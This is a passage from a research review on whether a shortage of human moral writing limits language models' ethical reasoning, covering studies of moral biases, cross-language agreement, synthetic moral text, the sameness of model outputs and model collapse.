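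Across 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria found only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in the philosophers'. But many of the models' additions concerned method, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers more often named particular consequences, such as damage to someone's career or reputation. If these models can still learn something from human writing, it is probably this kind of detail.

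### A model against a newspaper ethicist

In a better-known comparison, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas, given by GPT-4o and by Kwame Anthony Appiah in "The Ethicist". According to Scientific American, the raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

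Readers' ratings are not strong evidence that models already have enough text to learn from, because a reader who enjoys an answer may not notice what it leaves out. An answer scored with a rubric loses points for a missing consideration, however well it reads. In MoReBench, analyses that experts had deliberately written at low, medium and high quality got clearly different scores.

Ratings also depend on things other than the reasoning. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style influenced the results of an earlier experiment, in which people compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of university students. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers tried to remove the effect of style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model for its own. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more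 with justifications they believed a human had written, whether or not one had.

Appiah's columns are also a poor test for a shortage of text, because they deal with ordinary dilemmas about relatives, friends and money, and GPT-4o may have trained on some of the columns.

### Biases on familiar questions

Models make some of their clearest mistakes on this kind of everyday question. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people in a series of studies. According to an earlier version of the paper, the first study compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans who considered 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger bias toward inaction than the people did.

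In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most models, unlike the people, also leaned toward answering "no". Such a model might answer "no" both when the caretaker asks whether to report the colleague in the boiler room and when the caretaker asks whether to keep quiet. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Reddit's advice forums contain billions of tokens, so a lack of discussion can't easily explain errors on these dilemmas.

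PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the last study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one with pretraining only, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and one called Centaur with a different kind of fine-tuning. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. According to 404 Media, they suspect that companies' efforts to make chatbots seem ethical or friendly are partly to blame. The comparison is good evidence against the shortage explanation, although it covers only one family of models.

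Better fine-tuning examples would probably correct models' moral errors, and those examples are text too. But the problem is choosing the right examples rather than finding enough of them. In Anthropic's tests, three million tokens of advice were enough to change Claude's conduct.

Small changes in wording can affect models' moral judgements as much as fine-tuning does. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", although the labels have no moral relevance.

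Models can also correctly identify which acts people condemn but be wrong about how strongly people condemn them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings rose and fell with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Too little moral text in training would more likely lead a model to put the acts in the wrong order than to exaggerate its ratings.

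Differences between companies' models also point to fine-tuning. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 percent of the requests that would violate a principle of duty-based ethics. xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused, with little reflection on whether they were right. Different training text may explain part of the gap, but this is hard to check because companies keep their data private. Still, Anthropic's constitution sets a higher standard of honesty for Claude than ordinary human ethics does, so at least some of Claude's strictness is deliberate.

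### Languages and unfamiliar cases

The shortage explanation fits better when models' moral errors are compared across languages. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid and colleagues tested 13 open models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, some from 2026. One set of dilemmas came with verdicts collected separately from speakers of six languages, so translation can't explain the results. The scores below show the 13 models' average agreement with those speakers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

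| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Hindi has several hundred million speakers but far less text online than English, so its low score fits a shortage of text. But the shortage may be of Hindi text in general rather than moral writing in particular. Testing the same models on Hindi questions unrelated to ethics would help separate the two. Speakers of some languages may also have disagreed more about the dilemmas, which would make the majority's verdict harder to predict.

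Other results from the study fit the shortage explanation less well. On questions that Chinese speakers had written and judged, the models scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, and slightly better in English than in Chinese. Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score, reasoned mainly about consequences in five of the six languages and mainly about duties in Hindi. The models' choices had little consistent connection with the moral values that speakers of each language reported. Models therefore seem to apply much the same moral ideas across languages, which helps where text is scarce but can misrepresent the people who speak the language.

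Evidence on unusual cases is more limited. On *MORU*, a benchmark of moral reasoning under uncertainty, GPT-5.2 scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 79.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67.6. All the models tested were weak at being cautious about new kinds of entity whose moral status is unclear. Few people have written about such entities, so a shortage of text could explain that weakness. A shortage would not so easily explain why the models were just as consistently weak at intellectual humility, which philosophers and preachers have recommended for centuries.

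Hardly anyone has tested the prediction about moral traditions. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test models' moral competence and found that nearly all the theories behind them were Western. One exception used ancient Sanskrit moral tales. MoReBench has the same gap, since more than four fifths of its experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada. A model could have learned little about Confucian or Yoruba ethics and still do well on almost every existing test.

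### Acting on moral ideas, and noticing when they apply

Snoswell and colleagues also conclude that models understand moral concepts much better than they act on them. They call this gap a "capability overhang", because better training could get models to use the understanding they already have. A shortage of moral argument wouldn't explain the gap, since a model that had seen too little argument should also be bad at discussing ethics. The evidence on conduct is limited, though, because only two of the 69 papers put models in interactive situations where one choice affects the next.

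Most of the tests also make moral problems too easy to spot because the writer has already removed nearly everything irrelevant, as in invented hospital cases. The researchers counted only one paper of the 69 that gave models raw information and left them to find the moral issue in it.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave 12 published dilemmas to six models from 2024 and early 2025 and to members of the public, and kept the best human answer to each. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all beat the human answers at identifying the morally relevant facts, and no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any measure.

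The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. This time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were worse than the humans at identifying the relevant facts, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were about as good as the humans. The researchers estimated that people would prefer Claude's answer to the human one about 53 times in 100 on the published cases and 41 times in 100 on the new ones.

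These ratings also came from ordinary readers, who saw no significant difference between professional philosophers and the public either. The philosophers may have been no better, or the readers may have been unable to tell. The models are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with recent ones. Lazar worked on both this study and the more favorable analysis of MoReBench, and the two are compatible, since models may be good at analyzing a tidy dilemma and still overlook the moral problem in an untidy one.

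This weakness could come from a shortage of writing that explains why some details of a case don't matter. Philosophers leave irrelevant details out of their examples, and court judgments omit most of what the lawyers said. Hospital ethics notes would probably be more useful, but they are private. Forum posts are full of irrelevant detail, but the replies seldom explain why it doesn't matter. The weakness could also come from fine-tuning on short, clear questions, and nobody has run an experiment to separate the two causes.

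### Whether scarce labels are the limit

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports a common view that "scarcity of high-quality labels" limits efforts to teach models morality. The paper tests whether models need human labels at all, using four models that had only been pretrained: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B.

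The method has a model label the examples itself, without any human verdicts. An algorithm starts with random labels for a few examples, then repeatedly adds or changes a label. It generally keeps a change if the labels become easier for the model to predict from one another without contradicting each other.

On 2,024 examples from the Commonsense Norm Bank, the dataset behind Delphi, all four models' labels matched people's verdicts at least 81 percent of the time. That was as good as or better than fine-tuning on human labels. On ETHICS, another set of moral questions, human labels did better at first, but their advantage mostly disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on the models' own labels. On the everyday moral questions in ETHICS, Mistral 7B improved from 67 to 96 percent.

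A shortage of labels therefore did not limit the models on these tests, because they had already learned the verdicts in pretraining. Both datasets were public before the models came out, so some models may have seen the answers. The result also depends on the human text used in pretraining, and it applies to verdicts, not the reasoning behind them.

The method helped much less on questions about utilitarianism, where the smaller Llama model improved only from 52 to 60 percent. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of adding up consequences for different people. Their example makes that doubtful, since the model only has to judge which of two afternoons with a younger brother was more pleasant. A model may have no clear basis for choosing, and training on more moral philosophy would not provide one.

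A method that looks for agreement among a model's own verdicts also cannot correct a prejudice that runs consistently through them. New labels from Hindi speakers might therefore still be useful, since the models predicted those speakers' verdicts so badly. But more labels would do little to reduce the tendency to answer "no", and they would probably help only slightly with untidy cases. For those, a model needs examples in which someone explains which facts matter and why the rest do not.

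## What synthetic moral text keeps and loses

Models can write such examples faster and far more cheaply than people can. Claude wrote the advice that improved its own conduct in Anthropic's tests. This text could make the shortage of human moral writing unimportant, or it could fill training sets with a few familiar arguments in many wordings.

### How developers make it

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What people still supply |
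|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A human document and an instruction about style | Similar content in new words, often shorter | The facts, the reasons and the judgment |
| Filling in templates | The structure of a dilemma | Many versions of the dilemma, usually without an answer | The structure, and a check that each story fits it |
| Writing from principles | A constitution or a list of values | Essays, stories or conversations that apply the principles | The principles, and the human writing that the model learned from |

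*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes rewriting web pages as clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers. Either could damage a moral argument. Wikipedia avoids taking sides, so a rewrite of the longer reply to the caretaker in that style might keep the fire and the pension but drop the advice. A rewrite may also be too short to hold a long argument. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewrites had a limit of 1,024 tokens and averaged 708, while the average source document had 1,243. A philosophy paper of 19,000 tokens would lose most of the steps in its argument at that limit unless the developer rewrote it in pieces.

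Small omissions can matter too. In an example from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the writer of a post has an old gaming chair from an ex, who gave it because the writer needed one and said after the breakup to keep it. A third-person retelling leaves out the need and when the ex said to keep the chair. Retelling posts in the third person changed 27.3 percent of the models' verdicts. Much of that is probably because the models are oversensitive to wording, but dropping details like these also changes the moral question.

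For general pretraining, having a model rewrite human text works better than having it write new text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that every rewriting method it compared did better than Cosmopedia, a collection a model wrote from scratch. Which model does the rewriting seems to matter little. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), adding text rewritten by different families of model raised scores by 3.4 to 4.4 points over a baseline of 45.5 percent, and models with better general scores were not better rewriters. Much of the value therefore seems to come from the human source, though neither study tested moral reasoning.

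A model can also add to a human document instead of replacing it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a model read part of each of 51.4 million web documents and write a first-person reflection on it, guided by a constitution. The reflections total 2.7 billion tokens, slightly more than the central estimate of all accessible human moral deliberation, but they average only 53 tokens each, which leaves little room for deliberation.

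Even so, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the reflections from the start chose the misaligned option in unfamiliar dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than one trained without them. In smaller runs, replacing the reflections with plain summaries removed most of the gain on a test of the constitution, so the models were learning from the judgments and not just from the extra text.

Templates give researchers more control over a dilemma. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) starts with three distinctions from philosophy and psychology: whether a harm is a means to a good result or a side effect, whether it would happen anyway, and whether someone causes it or fails to prevent it. GPT-4 filled in the people and events. The resulting test, OffTheRails, has 50 scenarios with eight versions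 each, for a total of 400 items.

In one scenario, an architect named Noor can improve a park by closing it for a while. In one version the park closes only if she goes ahead, in another the city will close it regardless, and in a third a colleague does the work and Noor doesn't stop it. The researchers asked 100 people about ten of the scenarios. Participants judged a harm less permissible if it was a means to an end or was avoidable, but both effects were weak, and whether Noor acted or failed to intervene made no clear difference. The researchers suspect that the stories left too much unspecified, since a reader may assume that somebody else would renovate the park.

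GPT-4 also couldn't reliably tell a means from a side effect when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers had to generate them separately and supervise that step. Even a perfect item would contain only a question, and someone would still have to write the deliberation.

Templates can also be written to leave out detail. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt to generate dilemmas from named moral principles. The dilemmas must involve several parties with conflicting interests, have no obviously correct answer, and use generic names and places to avoid references to particular cultures. That is sensible for a test, but a training set full of such dilemmas would teach a model little about moral questions that depend on culture, such as what a son in Lagos owes his parents.

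Generating moral text from written principles requires the least human writing. Khursheed and colleagues, like Anthropic, took small parts of a constitution and had Claude write text based on each one. Lowet and Kurzeja used a single Claude model to draft, rewrite and score more than 1,300 tokens of training text for each of the roughly 34,000 tokens in Claude's constitution. According to Baines and colleagues, developers usually vary the document type and setting but keep the values consistent. A podcast transcript and a blog post may therefore make the same argument, and a collection built this way will contain little real disagreement unless someone plans for it.

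### What would have to survive

Preserving human deliberation means keeping more than its conclusions. For the caretaker's question, a good collection of replies would have:

- **Valid reasons.** The danger of fire is a reason to act because nobody else knows that the colleague is there.
- **Relevant detail.** The heater and the pension stay in, and the color of the boiler can go.
- **Real disagreement.** Some writers argue for reporting him and others for silence, and each makes the best case for that view.
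- **Minority views.** A few writers might think that the school itself owes him a room.
- **Readiness to change one's mind.** A writer changes the advice on learning about the heater, but not on learning the colleague's name.

Disagreement and minority views can only be judged across a whole collection, so a thousand excellent replies could lack both. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that paraphrases of one position should count as a single view, and that a measure of breadth must be paired with a check that people support the views or consider them defensible. Otherwise a model could score well by inventing opinions that nobody holds.

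Valid reasons are the hardest of these to measure, and a change in a model's behavior doesn't show that a text contains them. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote documents to encourage compassion for animals, appeals to trusted institutions worked especially well. But a trusted institution's concern for animals is at best an indirect reason to care about them.

### People and models on the same questions

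Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, made the most direct comparison of human and model arguments. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 New York Times debates and 448 longer ones from 61 Boston Review forums, then had five models from different companies answer the same questions. Another model extracted the arguments and judged which ones overlapped. Its judgments matched those of each of two researchers 93 percent of the time on whether two main arguments were substantially the same.

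| Share of arguments with no close match in the same group | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting points, among essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |

In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced essays in favor of keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, but others wrote about cultures that define cleanliness differently, the religious meaning of purification, or the futility of suburban rules. The models' supporting points were also more general and hedged, while people more often used concrete points specific to the topic. On questions with two clear sides, 76.1 percent of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4 percent of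 the models' essays.

The comparison probably favors people. Editors invited these writers, presumably in part because they would disagree, and randomly chosen writers would repeat one another more. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's several answers to one representative argument before comparing the models. And an argument can be unique because it is bad. Still, the gap between 65 and 3 percent seems too large for these factors to fully explain.

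*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole with judgments from ten models, and sorts the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up 35.2 percent. The two lists shared nine values, but autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. When people were almost evenly divided, even the best models often kept giving one verdict, usually "acceptable".

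The gap is smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale where 1 means that all values come up equally often, people scored 0.57 and models 0.46. People had read the original posts, while the models saw retellings by GPT-4o-mini, which may have lacked some of the details that made people mention child welfare, for example.

Readiness to change one's mind is hard to distinguish from instability. When Claude and Gemini debated everyday dilemmas in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, both changed their verdicts about a third of the time. These changes may not show open-mindedness, because retelling a dilemma in the third person can change more than a quarter of verdicts without adding any reason.

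*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models' quick answers with their answers after reasoning. The verdict changed in 1 to 9 percent of scenarios, and every model changed the ethical theory it named more often than its verdict. Reasoning therefore often produced a new justification for the same answer. People aren't a perfect standard either, since some participants in the experiment by Chen and colleagues revised their judgments after seeing only how many others agreed. Nobody seems to have measured how often human or synthetic moral writing shows someone changing a judgment for a good reason.

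### Sameness within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models generally produce similar answers. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, with 50 answers per model, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where identical answers score 1. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

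Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for those scores because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead measured answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains only part of their similarity.

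Neither study has human answers for comparison. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 80.5 percent of the models' metaphors for time used a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers from paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, include a human baseline, although none of their tasks involves ethics. They counted a human response as covered if at least one model response was close to it. For Harry Potter fan fiction, the models covered 47 percent of human passages on average, while an equal-sized sample of other human passages covered 89 percent. The models fell furthest behind on the most unusual passages. The models were all open and had at most 32 billion parameters, but the larger ones had no consistent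 advantage.

The number of synthetic tokens is a poor measure of how many ideas they contain. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a study of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

Fine-tuning probably causes part of the narrowing. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reviews evidence that training on people's preferences concentrates a model's answers on a few options. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes between a model not learning the rarer perspectives in its training data and learning them but not producing them. A better prompt can help only in the second case.

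### Model collapse

The loss can grow when developers train each new model on the previous model's output. This growing loss is called model collapse. Suppose 1 percent of human texts on some question express a certain view. The chance that a random sample of 100 texts omits the view is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and a model trained only on such a sample has no examples of it. If the model generates 100 new texts at random, with each view as likely to appear as it was in the sample, and the next model trains only on those, the chance that the view has vanished rises to about 53 percent, and later rounds can't restore it once it has.

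A larger sample will probably include a view found in 1 percent of texts, but it can still miss rarer views. A sample of 10,000 texts has a 37 percent chance of missing a view found in one text in 10,000. These odds hold only if the model expresses each view as often as people do. If it expresses the 1 percent view half as often, a sample of 100 of its texts has a 61 percent chance of missing that view.

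Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed the effect in a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34, and the score rose by 20 to 28 points when later models were trained without any of the original data. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

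Their method of generating text probably made matters worse, because it searched for likely continuations instead of sampling from everything the model might write. Developers also have little reason to throw away their human text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested that objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* with small models trained on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed as good or improved when the researchers added the output to the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so strictly the experiment shows the value of keeping the original text, whether or not humans wrote it.

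They also proved the result for a simple statistical model. If new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If data accumulate, generation *i* adds at most 1/*i*² of that amount, because each generation's output is a smaller share of the total data. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit.

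But a bound on average error doesn't protect every detail. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline and kept broad differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer had glasses or accessories. Minority views in a collection of moral writing could disappear in the same way, because losing them hardly changes the average error.

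Later theoretical results are mixed. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing in real data generally doesn't fix model collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. But it compares mixed data with an equal amount of real data, a stricter test than whether error grows without limit. *Position* (2025) traces much of the dispute to such differences in what researchers mean by collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that other models can still collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still lists a high enough share of real data among the remedies.

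For moral writing, dilution seems a more realistic danger than collapse. Suppose a developer keeps all 2.4 billion accessible tokens of human deliberation and adds 24 billion synthetic ones. A view found in 1 percent of the human text and none of the synthetic text now makes up 0.09 percent of the total. Training on the human part four times raises that to 0.29 percent. The view remains in the training data, but far more of the text omits it. AI-written forum posts will have a similar effect on new collections of human writing unless developers can filter them out.

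### Remedies and how much they help

Mixing in human text is the simplest remedy. *DataOrchestra* (2026) found that models trained only on the output of two existing rewriting methods did poorly. Replacing half of that output with carefully selected human pages, and keeping only the best rewrites, made both methods work better than unrewritten text alone. Randomly chosen human pages helped less reliably. The paper's own method did best without any mixing, largely because it leaves good human passages as they are. That would suit a well-argued dissent, which a rewrite would do little to improve.

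Rewriting with varied prompts also helps, but *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports that the benefit levels off at around 20 billion tokens. Even good rewrites have a narrower vocabulary than their sources. *Recycling the Web* (2025) found fewer distinct pairs of neighboring words in rewritten text than in the same amount of human web text.

Other remedies change how models generate text:

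| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling five models, each asked for varied essays (Kim and colleagues) | Distinct human main arguments covered | 50–55% | 73.9% | |
| More random sampling (Yang and colleagues) | Fan fiction passages covered | 40% | 53% | 89% |
| Prompts that ask for unusual answers (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Share of the most common idea | 48% | 34–35% | |
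| Sampling values that people mention (*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*) | Average gap from people's verdicts | 22 points | 8 points | |
| The same | Share of the models' ten favorite values | 81.6% | 51.3% | |

Asking models for variety produces it, but often not the kind found in human writing. When Kim and colleagues asked for essays that differed as much as possible, 82 percent of Gemini's main arguments were unique, a higher share than among people. But about half of the models' arguments matched nothing the human writers had said. Some of those may be good new ideas, but nobody checked how many. More random sampling also pushes more of the output outside the range of human responses. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, unusual prompts made the most common idea less dominant without significantly increasing the number of distinct ideas.

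Using several models helps less than one might expect because the models resemble each other. The five models in *Argument Collapse* together covered 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people made, but only 67.8 percent of the arguments that only one person made. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, a panel of models came only one point closer to people's verdicts than the best single model.

Sampling for disagreement had the largest measured benefit on moral questions. The researchers counted which values people mention for each type of dilemma, drew a few at random for each answer, and told the model to reason from them. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap between models and people fell from 31 points to 5. The researchers counted the values in the same human explanations they used for the comparison, so the gain might be smaller on new dilemmas. The method also needs thousands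 of human explanations, and a model told to care about loyalty may still give a poor reason for it.

### Better documents, narrower collections

Synthetic text can improve on individual sources. In a forum thread, one person may mention the fire, another the pension and a third the children, and none of them addresses the conflict. A model can combine these points in one reply that meets all four conditions for moral deliberation. It can also translate the reply, remove a Victorian author's assumptions about wives, or add to a hospital dilemma the irrelevant facts that invented cases usually lack.

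A collection can become less varied even as its individual documents improve. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which stories written with AI help were rated more creative than those written without it, but were also more similar to each other. Selecting the best synthetic essays could reduce variety further. Kim and colleagues found that evaluators meant to reflect human preferences favored common arguments and essays written by models.

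The worry about one company's outlook is strongest when a short document governs every stage. If a constitution undervalues loyalty to family, and a model drafts, revises and scores text by that constitution, nothing in the process prompts a correction. Using another company's model may not help much. Minder and colleagues used a Qwen model from China to write their reflections, and the models they trained had priorities that correlated strongly with those of leading companies' aligned models. This shows how easily the same outlook can spread to models that other people train, though it isn't evidence of accidental spread, because the constitution was meant to produce such priorities.

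How much this matters depends on the subject. A company wants every copy of its model to refuse blackmail, so millions of tokens repeating one view of blackmail do little harm. But careful people disagree about whether to move a reluctant mother into a care home, and the minority may be right. For questions like that, synthetic text seems most useful when people supply the positions and awkward details and a model helps draft the text. Someone other than the model also has to check for missing views, because a model asked to list them will tend to produce the ones it already writes.
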